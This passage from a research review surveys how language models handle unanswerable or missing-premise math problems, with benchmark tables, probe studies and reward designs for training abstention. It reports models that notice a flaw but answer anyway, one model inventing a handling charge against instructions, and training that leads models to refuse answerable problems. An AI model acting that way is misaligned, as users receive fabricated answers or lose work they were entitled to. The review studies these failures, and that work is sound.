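Some individual errors are clearer. One unanswerable problem says that Marissa makes ¾ as many pounds of chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and asks for their total over 12 hours. If Ruiz makes r pounds an hour, Marissa makes 1.5r and the total is 30r, but the problem doesn't give r. Models often introduced variables like this but then said they couldn't determine the values, which wrongly implies that a better solver could. Models made the opposite error on a question about a joke removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons. The question has an answer, but models that didn't know it often called the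 question vague.

To train models on the distinction, Ren and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite math problems. Some rewrites lacked necessary information, while others still had a unique answer but were much harder, for instance because the solver had to count solutions over a huge range. Each original problem was rewritten at most once, so the two kinds don't form matched pairs. The training set had 2,852 answerable problems, 554 problems with missing information, and 1,594 problems that were meant to be too hard.

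During reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer or a correct report, earned 0 for admitting its limits on a problem it should have solved, and lost 1 point for any other response. On the math part of UA-Bench, the score for "I can't find it" rose from 23.3% to 53.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 18.7% to 60.8% for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. The score for "no answer exists" went from 68.6% to 68.5% for the smaller model and from 47.4% to 66.2% for Qwen3-8B. Neither model solved fewer problems after training.

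The labels for the hard rewrites are uncertain. GPT-4o mini had to confirm that each problem had a unique answer, although the problems were meant to be extremely difficult to solve without a computer. The rewriting prompt also asked only for a problem, not its answer, so there was presumably no reference answer to check a model's solution against. A model might also learn to associate huge ranges with "I can't find it". But that wouldn't easily explain why, after training on math alone, the score for "I can't find it" on factual questions rose from 7.6% to 20.7% for the smaller model and from 35.6% to 54.1% for Qwen3-8B.

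## Do models notice missing information, and do they act on it?

Language models often write partway through their reasoning that a problem seems to be missing information, and then answer it anyway. How often this happens varies widely between models and depends heavily on whether the prompt mentions that a problem may have no answer.

### Scores from 2026

Some of the newest results come from Soohak, whose refusal set contains 99 problems that were flawed by accident. Son and colleagues tested eleven models on this set, all with extended reasoning. The table shows the results for eight of them and their scores on Soohak's hardest answerable problems.

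| Model | Flaws diagnosed, average of three runs | Flaws diagnosed at least once | Hardest answerable problems solved, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% | 47.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
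| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, no model exceeds 50% on the flawed problems. This is true of the averages, but six of the eleven models diagnosed more than half of the problems at least once. The 50% line also means little, because GLM-5 was right in 147 of its 297 responses and two more would have put it above half. GLM-5 was also inconsistent, failing in about a third of its attempts on the problems it diagnosed at least once.

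How well a model solved problems did not reliably predict how well it diagnosed flaws in them. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B solved similar shares of the hardest problems, but GLM-5 found the most flaws and Qwen3-235B found almost none. The default limit of 16,384 tokens (words or fragments of words) may have cut Qwen3-235B off on some problems. But when Son and colleagues raised the limit to 81,920, the share of flaws it diagnosed at least once rose only from 5.1% to 9.1%.

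It is unclear how the team graded these responses. The paper describes a judge model that receives only the reference answer and the final answer extracted from the response. If the same judge graded responses to the flawed problems, it could have missed a diagnosis that appeared before the final answer.

Scores on the Missing-Premise Benchmark are lower still. Of the nine models that Tong and colleagues tested, GPT-5 scored highest, with 20.07 out of 100, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, with 4.11. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20. Any response that avoids a definite answer earns at least 50, so GPT-5 gave such responses in at most about 40% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in at most about 12%.

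The newest models in these two tests date from early 2026, so the scores may not hold for models that developers have released since.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

Older results on UMWP look better, but most of its problems contain vague or odd wording. In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 85.24% on UMWP, compared with 93.16% for people and 66.7% for a program that always refuses. Models did much worse when an otherwise ordinary problem was missing a single number.

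Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each response on MiP-GSM8K and MiP-MATH explicitly identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for the information. The table also gives the average response length on MiP-GSM8K. The first four models in the table and s1.1 are reasoning models.

| Model | Abstained, MiP-GSM8K | Tokens, originals | Tokens, variants | Abstained, MiP-MATH |
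|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 55.7% | 348 | 838 | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24.6% | 519 | 2,302 | 5.8% |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 156 | 103 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 212 | 202 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 246 | 219 | 15.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 16.0% | 1,896 | 5,024 | 15.4% |

None of these models abstained on more than 1.4% of the GSM8K originals, so the higher rates do not come from general caution. Most of the reasoning models abstained less than the others, but o1 abstained more than any of them. The last two rows are a closer comparison, because s1.1 is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after further training on written-out reasoning. Its abstention rate was 28 percentage points lower than Qwen's on MiP-GSM8K, but the same on the much smaller MiP-MATH set.

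When the question had nothing to do with the story, like the one about pencils in a story about cookies, most models usually abstained. On MiP-SVAMP, GPT-4o abstained 96.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84.3%, but s1.1 abstained only 57.0% of the time and often gave an answer instead.

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from: s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B. The models in each pair share an architecture and most of their training, so those factors can't explain a difference. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average.

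That average covers all 20 datasets, which include questions about medicine, morals and current events, so it does not isolate the effect on questions with missing premises. The decline also appeared on the benchmark's math and science sets, including GSM8K-Abstain and UMWP. On these sets, s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than Qwen2.5 did, so the training had improved accuracy.

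A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether responses were abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on responses by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither of those is a reasoning model, so the judge's accuracy on the reasoning models' answers is less certain. Still, Fan and colleagues found a similar decline for s1.1 on GSM8K problems, using a different judge and a different method of removing information.

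The evidence is mixed on whether model size helps. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) abstained about equally often on average across AbstentionBench. On Soohak, the standard Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters diagnosed 5% of the flaws at least once, and the one with 32 billion diagnosed 28%. But the smallest, with 0.6 billion, diagnosed 11%, and the much larger Qwen3-235B diagnosed only 5%.

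### Longer reasoning on flawed problems

Reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, or more, when a premise was missing, while non-reasoning models wrote about the same amount or less. In an extreme case, Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 only "What is the value of a?" It wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2.

Much of the extra text repeated earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 4 times per response on the GSM8K originals and about 45 times on the variants. The number of separate steps rose from 21 to 54. Some increase is natural, because a model can normally stop once it has an answer that passes a check. No answer to a variant passes, so a model that doesn't abstain has no obvious place to stop.

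These figures don't show whether long reasoning makes models abstain less or is only a sign that they are stuck. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by cutting off s1.1's reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens and making it answer. With more reasoning, it solved more answerable problems, but its abstention rate did not improve on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on UMWP. They saw the same trend in the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but mixed results when they varied o1's reasoning effort.

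On Soohak, more reasoning effort also helped only with answerable problems. When Son and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's effort from medium to high, the share of the hardest problems it solved at least once rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, but the share of flawed problems it diagnosed at least once fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. With a higher token limit as well, it solved 29.7% and diagnosed 55.6%. There were only 99 flawed problems, so a fall of 5 to 8 points could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

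Ending a model's reasoning earlier sometimes helped it abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Dynasor-CoT, which is designed to save computing time by ending the reasoning once a model's intermediate results are consistent. On SUM's unanswerable problems, it cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average response from 4,878 tokens to 1,869 and raised its abstention rate from 21.1% to 56.3%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. For Qwen3-8B, abstention rose from 47.2% to 65.6%, and accuracy hardly changed.

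Part of this gain may come from models finishing their responses. Liu and colleagues limited responses to 10,000 tokens, so a model still repeating the same reasoning at the limit had failed to abstain. Ending its reasoning early gave it a chance to abstain within the limit.

### What the prompt changes

The prompt can change the results more than the choice of model does. In ReliableMath, Xue and colleagues tested each model with a standard prompt for solving math problems and with one that also let the model call a problem unsolvable or say it didn't know.

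GPT-5 judged the reasoning, and a fixed rule checked the final answers. The table gives both scores on the unsolvable variants.

| Model | Reasoning identifies flaw, standard prompt | Reasoning identifies flaw, "unsolvable" allowed | Final answer "unsolvable", standard prompt | Final answer "unsolvable", "unsolvable" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.8% | 70.8% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 36.9% | 59.6% | 0.0% | 46.5% |
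| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.7% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 27.3% | 0.1% | 33.5% |
| o3-mini | 14.6% | 25.8% | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The zeros under the standard prompt are partly a matter of format, because that prompt never offered "unsolvable" as an answer.

Allowing models to answer that a problem was flawed also changed their reasoning. The share of variants in which GPT-4o identified the flaw rose by 17 percentage points, and the share for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model rose by 23. These models apparently looked harder for flaws once they were told there might be some. DeepSeek-R1's share rose less, so most of the change in its final answers came from reporting flaws it could already find.

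The option did not completely close the gap between noticing a flaw and reporting it. DeepSeek-R1 identified the flaw in 70.8% of the variants but answered "unsolvable" for only 54.9%, so in at least 15.9% of the variants it found the flaw but did not report it in its answer.

Accuracy on solvable problems did not fall much. DeepSeek-R1's final answers were right 74.8% of the time with the standard prompt and 73.5% with the other prompt. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by four points, and o3-mini's rose by five. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote less on unsolvable problems, averaging 4,400 tokens instead of 6,500.

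Small models hardly responded to the change in prompt. With the second prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B solved 57.5% of the solvable problems but called almost no problems unsolvable. Xue and colleagues suggest that such models have learned to answer math problems so thoroughly that they no longer follow other instructions well.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave seven models the ReliableMath problems with four prompts, ranging from a standard one to one that described the source of the flaw. The models abstained more often on the unsolvable problems with each stronger hint. They rarely abstained on the solvable problems, but the team could not test those with the strongest hint because they have no flaw to describe.

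Prompting does not always work so well. Tong and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to express its uncertainty in words, and it scored only 9.58 on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, compared with 8.66 after training on answerable problems alone. The gap was much wider on UMWP's unanswerable problems, where the model scored 32.01 with prompting and 8.84 with that training. However, the scoring gives plain abstentions only half marks.

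A user who forgets to mention a number won't warn the model that one may be missing, so scores without a hint are closer to what that user would experience. Scores with a hint better measure what a model can notice.

### Doubt without abstention

Fan and colleagues looked for doubt in the models' reasoning. They split each response into steps at the blank lines, had GPT-4o judge three times per step whether the model suspected that the problem was unsolvable, and took the majority verdict. On MiP-GSM8K, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses expressed such doubt in at least one step. The model abstained on only 16.5% of the problems, so about 79% of its responses expressed doubt but did not abstain.

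The other reasoning models examined this way behaved similarly, with doubt rates of 83.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 99.6% for QwQ-32B and 100% for s1.1. Doubt also came early, first appearing around the second step on average in DeepSeek-R1's responses.

These percentages may be too high, because a response counts if even one step is flagged as doubtful, and the responses are long. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 2% of steps, a response with 54 steps would have about a two-in-three chance of containing a false alarm. But the first false alarm would usually come much later than the second step, so the early doubts are probably real.

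Expressing doubt also doesn't always show that a model has noticed missing information, because reasoning models are trained to question their own work and do so on answerable problems too. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but its precision fell because it also counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions. The effect was strongest for models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise their own reasoning.

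Xue and colleagues used a stricter criterion, which required the reasoning to identify the actual flaw. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 met it for 59.8% of the ReliableMath variants. That is probably a better estimate of how often the model notices what is wrong, at least for competition problems, and it is still far above the model's abstention rate.

To examine how models fail when they are explicitly allowed to abstain, Liu and colleagues gave five reasoning models problems from SUM. They instructed the models to use only the information provided, make no further assumptions, and answer "I don't know" with a reason if the information was insufficient. In some failed responses, the model invented an answer. In others, it reached the token limit without a conclusion, which they call cognitive fixation.

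In one problem, for example, the solver has to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an operation that the problem never defines. One response pointed this out and abstained. Another kept returning to the sentence that introduces the operation, considered that information might be missing, and then tried properties the operation might have.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted each failed attempt at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model could abstain correctly. Correct abstention was less common when the model had gone on to invent an answer, but it became more common as the models got larger. The repeated interruptions gave a model several chances to say "I don't know", so some of those replies may have been luck.

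To check for luck, the team also asked the models at each point to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and most could. But this request reveals that the problem is flawed, so a model that hadn't noticed the flaw could have found it only after being asked. The doubts in Fan and colleagues' data don't have this weakness, because the models raised them unprompted.

Liu and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in the reply "I don't know" from the probabilities they assigned to its words. This confidence was lower in responses that ended in failure than in those that ended in a correct abstention. In the failed responses, the models may therefore have given abstention some probability, but not enough to produce it.

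### Solvability in internal activations

Researchers can also look for signs of noticing in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes internally for each token. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Given an activation vector h, it calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)),

where the weights w are fitted to labelled examples. Here p is the estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable. If a probe works on new problems, the activations contain information about whether a problem can be answered. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it decides what to write.

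Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM, sampling 1,000 activations from the reasoning on each problem. On new problems, they averaged the probe's predictions over the reasoning so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and was above 80% by the end for most of the five models. With the usual prompt, the same models abstained on 17% to 54% of SUM's unanswerable problems.

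They then used the probes to increase abstention without changing the models' weights. Their system monitored the activations as the model reasoned, and intervened to encourage the model to abstain when it detected signs that the model had recognised the problem as unanswerable.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable SUM problems | With intervention | Answerable SUM problems solved | With intervention |
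|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Most of the additional abstentions came with a correct explanation. The Llama model gave the right reason on 53.2% of problems, up from 14.4%. This is good evidence that the models could often identify what was missing but needed an intervention to report it. The gains were smaller on UMWP, where Qwen3-8B rose from 80.0% to 87.3%, though there was less room for improvement.

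Xiros and colleagues tried to separate what a model recognises from what it reports. They trained two probes on activations from responses to ReliableMath problems. Their "knowledge probe" predicts whether the problem is solvable, and their "verbalization probe" predicts whether the response treats it as solvable. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the responses for the verbalization probe. The team checked 100 of these labels by hand and found high agreement.

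The knowledge probe's AUC was between 0.655 and 0.872 across the seven models, and the verbalization probe's was between 0.831 and 0.937. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example from one class than to a random example from the other, so guessing would give 0.5. It makes sense that the verbalization probe's task is easier, because the activations come from the response whose verdict it has to predict. The knowledge probe can succeed only to the extent that the model has worked out whether the problem is solvable.

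The two probes use different but overlapping directions in activation space. The cosine similarity between their weights ranged from 0.255 to 0.647, where 1 would mean the same direction and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually be close to 0. Xiros and colleagues interpret these values as evidence of separate representations, but the overlap is considerable, especially in the larger Qwen3 models.

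The paper's main claim is that hints change what models report more than what they recognise. To test it, the team counted how often adding a hint changed each probe's verdict on an unsolvable problem. For Gemma 4 31B, the stronger of two general hints changed only the verbalization verdict in 55.2% of cases, only the knowledge verdict in 8.4%, and both in 6.7%. The other models showed the same pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.1 8B with the milder hint.

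The training method partly explains the knowledge probe's stability. The team trained both probes on responses to all the prompts together. A problem's true solvability is the same whatever the prompt, so the knowledge probe learned to give the same output with and without a hint. The verbalization labels do change with the prompt, because hints make models abstain more. Xue and colleagues' scores for the reasoning, a useful check on the probe, rose noticeably with a hint for several models, which suggests that hints also affect what models notice.

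A more direct test is to change the activations and see what the model does. Xiros and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing:

h′ = h + mαw.

Here w is the direction scaled to length 1, α is the average size of the activations in that layer, and m sets the strength of the change. They report that this change can make models abstain more often on unsolvable problems. An earlier study they cite, by Sanyal and colleagues, also found a direction related to solvability. Pushing the activations along it left the final answers unchanged, so a probe can evidently read information that doesn't control the answer.

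Both sets of probes could be detecting doubts that a reader would also see, because the activations come from text in which the model may already have written that something is missing. The probes could also be responding to traces of the editing instead of the missing information itself.

### Why models answer anyway

Training that rewards only correct answers could plausibly make models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The model first imitates example responses, then learns which responses people prefer, and finally undergoes reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Overall, abstention fell after the final stage, as one would expect if the rewards discouraged it.

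For questions with missing context, however, the sharpest drop came in the first stage of training, before the model was rewarded for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples used in that stage included too few of these questions. A model trained on thousands of complete problems with solutions may learn to always give a solution.

Tong and colleagues also found mixed results when they used reinforcement learning to train three models only on answerable problems. On the Missing-Premise Benchmark, Qwen3-8B fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B from 29.2 to 5.3, but Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.3 to 6.2. The Llama model also rose from 12.4 to 24.7 on UMWP's unanswerable problems. The results may differ because the team had first fine-tuned the Qwen models on its own synthetic data, which may have taught them good habits that they then lost, while the Llama model started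 with low scores.

Models can also pick up the behaviour by imitation, without any rewards. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to formulas with undefined variables. Afterwards, the model wrote longer responses to GSM8K problems and abstained less on the variants. The two reasoning models in AbstentionBench's comparison had also learned from written-out reasoning, so the 24% decline does not directly measure the effect of rewards. The o1 results on MiP-GSM8K show that reasoning models don't always abstain less than ordinary ones.

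Models may also answer because the prompt looks like an exam. A math problem followed by an instruction to put the final answer in a box implies that one exists, and the French pupils who calculated the captain's age probably drew a similar conclusion. The effect of the prompt in ReliableMath supports this explanation. But it can't be the only reason, because many models still answered when the instructions explicitly allowed them not to. In Liu and colleagues' tests, which gave that permission on every problem, three of the five models abstained on fewer than 40% of SUM's unanswerable problems.

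A more charitable explanation is that the model is guessing what the user meant. Fan and colleagues saw such guesses in the reasoning of several models, and o3-mini made an assumption in TreeCut's restaurant problems that it described as common in puzzles. If someone leaves out an obvious detail, a sensible guess saves them a second message, as long as the response includes the assumption.

Most responses don't seem to state an assumption. Because a stated assumption earns 25 points on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's average of 6.20 means that at least three-quarters of its responses gave a definite answer without mentioning one. GPT-5's score is less conclusive, since up to 80% of its responses could have stated an assumption.

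Liu and colleagues' test is stricter because its instructions told models not to make additional assumptions. One problem asks how much a customer would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement, but omits the handling charge. One model made up a charge of $9.99, used it in the calculation and gave 6 as its final answer. The user had asked it not to guess, so this can't be explained as an attempt to do what the user wanted.

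## What happens when models are trained on unanswerable variants?

Training can make a model abstain on most unanswerable problems, but it usually also makes the model answer fewer ordinary problems correctly. How many fewer depends on how mistakes affect the reward and on how many unanswerable problems the training includes.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Shi and colleagues trained four models by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. One run used competition problems with known answers, and a separate run replaced 10% of those problems with SUM's unanswerable variants.

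A response earned 1 point if it correctly answered an answerable problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable math problems after each kind of training.

| Model | UMWP, ordinary training | UMWP, 10% unanswerable | SUM, ordinary training | SUM, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 73% |
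| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 2% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1% |

The low abstention rates after ordinary training are partly a result of that training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, it abstained on 85%, so including them raised abstention well above its original rate.

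The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely learned to abstain. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that a model produces, so a model that almost never writes "I don't know" is rarely rewarded for it. But the model did learn to abstain when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, doing so about 90% of the time on average across the unanswerable test sets.

A model that refused every problem would score 100% on these tests, so it is essential to also check accuracy on answerable problems. Each cell below gives that accuracy after ordinary training, then after training with 10% unanswerable problems.

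| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| MATH500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| OlympiadBench | 25% → 23% | 25% → 23% | 11% → 9% | 23% → 22% |
| MinervaMath | 24% → 22% | 23% → 19% | 17% → 19% | 17% → 17% |
| AMC 2023 | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

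The paper lists Llama's drop on GSM8K as 1 point, but the scores beside it differ by 4 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the same test fell by 5 points, or about 66 problems, which is too many to attribute to the choice of test problems.

The largest losses were on the AMC set, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points. The set has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems, although the scores were averaged over eight runs to reduce noise. The model abstained on at most 4% of the unanswerable math problems, so it is unlikely to have lost those points by refusing AMC problems. The loss may be due to chance or to the smaller number of answerable problems in training.

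For the other models, over-refusal is a more plausible cause. But Shi and colleagues don't report how often the trained models abstained on answerable problems, so their results don't show how many answers became refusals and how many became mistakes.

### When refusing pays more than trying

The reward rule itself gives a model some reason to over-refuse. The author derived the following threshold, which does not appear in the paper. Let q be the share of training problems that are unanswerable, and let s be the model's chance of solving a particular problem if it is answerable. Suppose the model can't tell which problems are unanswerable. Abstaining then earns q on average, because it pays 1 point on that share of problems. Answering earns (1 − q)s. Abstaining therefore pays more when

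s < q/(1 − q).

| Unanswerable share of training problems | Abstaining pays if the chance of solving is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

If 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell which ones they were would gain by refusing only problems it was very unlikely to solve. At 30%, it would gain by refusing even problems it solves 40% of the time. At 50%, no strategy would do better than refusing everything, however good the model was at mathematics.

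The trained models did not refuse every problem. With half of the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B still solved about 45% of the answerable test problems on average, compared with 55% after ordinary training. The models must therefore have distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems to some extent.

A model with partial information can replace q in the formula with its own estimate of the chance that the problem at hand is missing something. If that estimate is 25%, refusing is the better choice when the model's chance of solving the problem is below 0.25/0.75, or one in three. The model could therefore refuse a hard problem even when the wording is only mildly suspicious. Accuracy scores would understate this effect, because refusing a problem that the model solves one time in ten lowers the expected number of correct answers by only 0.1.

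Wrong labels add to the incentive to refuse, because training on a SUM variant that is still answerable rewards refusal and gives nothing for a correct solution. The human review of SUM allows for at most 13% of variants being mislabeled this way. At that rate, they would make up about one in 70 of the solvable training problems if 10% of all training problems were variants, and about one in nine if 50% were.

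### How many unanswerable problems to include

Shi and colleagues compared training sets in which 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems were unanswerable. Including 1% had little effect on any model. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 80% of unanswerable questions when the share was 10% and 95% when it was 30%, with no further gain at 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on more than 80% at all three of these shares. These averages include a set of factual questions, and they are rough. In the paper's description of its graphs, Llama's rate is 20% to 25% with no unanswerable training problems, but in its table the rate is 1% or less on every set.

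The effect of a larger share of unanswerable variants on accuracy also varied by model. As the share rose from 0% to 50%, Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed between 50% and 53%. The two instruction-tuned models also learned to abstain faster, often levelling off within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150.

Tong and colleagues found a steeper trade-off when the reward favoured asking for the missing fact. They trained three versions of a model on 10,000 problems for 100 steps.

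| Unanswerable share | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Raising the share of unanswerable variants in the training data from 10% to 30% added 15.5 points on the Missing-Premise Benchmark and lowered scores on each of the ordinary tests by about 2.5 points. Raising it again to 50% added another 9.4 points and lowered each ordinary score by about 8. Tong and colleagues chose 30% for their main experiments. The best share probably depends on the model and the reward, since 10% was enough for three of the four models trained on SUM.

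### Paying for the reason

Under SUM's rule, a model that writes "I don't know" because it has found a missing number gets the same reward as one that writes it as a guess. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) makes most of the reward depend on the model's explanation for abstaining. In one example, x is positive, cos(arctan x) = x, and the task is to find x² + y. The condition gives x² = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, but the problem never defines y. Abstaining gets 0.3 points, and correctly explaining that y is undefined gets another 0.7. A response that doesn't put "I don't know" in the answer box gets neither, so a model that boxed 0.618 + y would get nothing.

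On answerable problems, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining loses 1. Any response in the required format earns 1 additional point, whether or not the problem is answerable.

The team first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate about 4,600 examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 had written the reasoning and, for unanswerable questions, the explanation of what was missing. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on SUM, with roughly 30% unanswerable problems. A small judge model compared each explanation with a reference explanation.

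The test set, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions from SUM and parts of AbstentionBench. It covers several subjects besides math, so the scores do not measure performance on math alone.

| Model or training | Answerable: solved | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
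| Same model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Imitation stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no extra training | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Before training, the small model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Afterwards, it abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did, and it identified the missing information more often. However, unlike DeepSeek-R1, it had been trained on questions from the same sources as the test.

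Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The version trained without unanswerable problems is a better comparison, since it shows what the rest of the training could achieve. It solved 67.5% of answerable questions and almost never over-refused. Compared with that version, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points and raised the over-refusal rate by about 20, so the model could probably have solved roughly half of the answerable questions it refused.

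The penalty for over-refusal still helped. Without it, the model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions and solved only 46.1%, though it also abstained on more of the unanswerable ones (82.4%). The same calculation as for SUM helps explain the difference. When 30% of problems are unanswerable and there is no penalty, a model that can't tell the problems apart gains by abstaining if its chance of solving a problem is below 43%, provided it also guesses the missing fact correctly. With the 1-point penalty, such a model never gains by abstaining. Even on a problem it has no chance of solving, a model gains by abstaining only if it is more than 50% sure that something is missing, or more than 77% sure if it can't explain what.

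Abstain-R1 still refused a fifth of the answerable questions, so the final reward rule can't be the only cause of over-refusal. Much of it probably arose before reinforcement learning, since the over-refusal rate was already 17.3% after the imitation stage alone.

The imitation stage also taught the model to explain its abstentions. With reinforcement learning alone, it abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but identified the missing information in only 8.5%. A model that rarely produces a good explanation can learn to earn the 0.3 points for abstaining long before it learns to earn the other 0.7. The extra reward for explanations made less difference once the model had seen examples, and removing it lowered the rate of identifying missing information from 55.1% to 50.2%.

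For the final scores, OpenAI's o4-mini compared the explanations with reference explanations written by DeepSeek-V3. A valid explanation could therefore lose credit for differing from the reference, for example when either of two missing facts would make the problem solvable.

### Rewarding questions and formulas

Tong and colleagues divided responses to unanswerable problems more finely, training with the same five categories they used for the Missing-Premise Benchmark. A model earned 1 point for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for giving the answer as a formula and 0.3 for abstaining. It lost 0.3 points for a definite answer if it stated its assumption and 1 point if it didn't. About 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

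They compared this method with ordinary training on answerable problems and with training that rewarded only "I don't know" on the unanswerable ones, as SUM does.

| Model | Training | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answerable problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 93.4% | 64.6% |
| | "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| | Questions and formulas | 51.7 | 91.5% | 92.6% | 64.2% |
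| Qwen3-14B | Answerable problems only | 5.3 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| | "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7% | 91.2% | 67.3% |
| | Questions and formulas | 57.2 | 90.6% | 92.8% | 69.6% |
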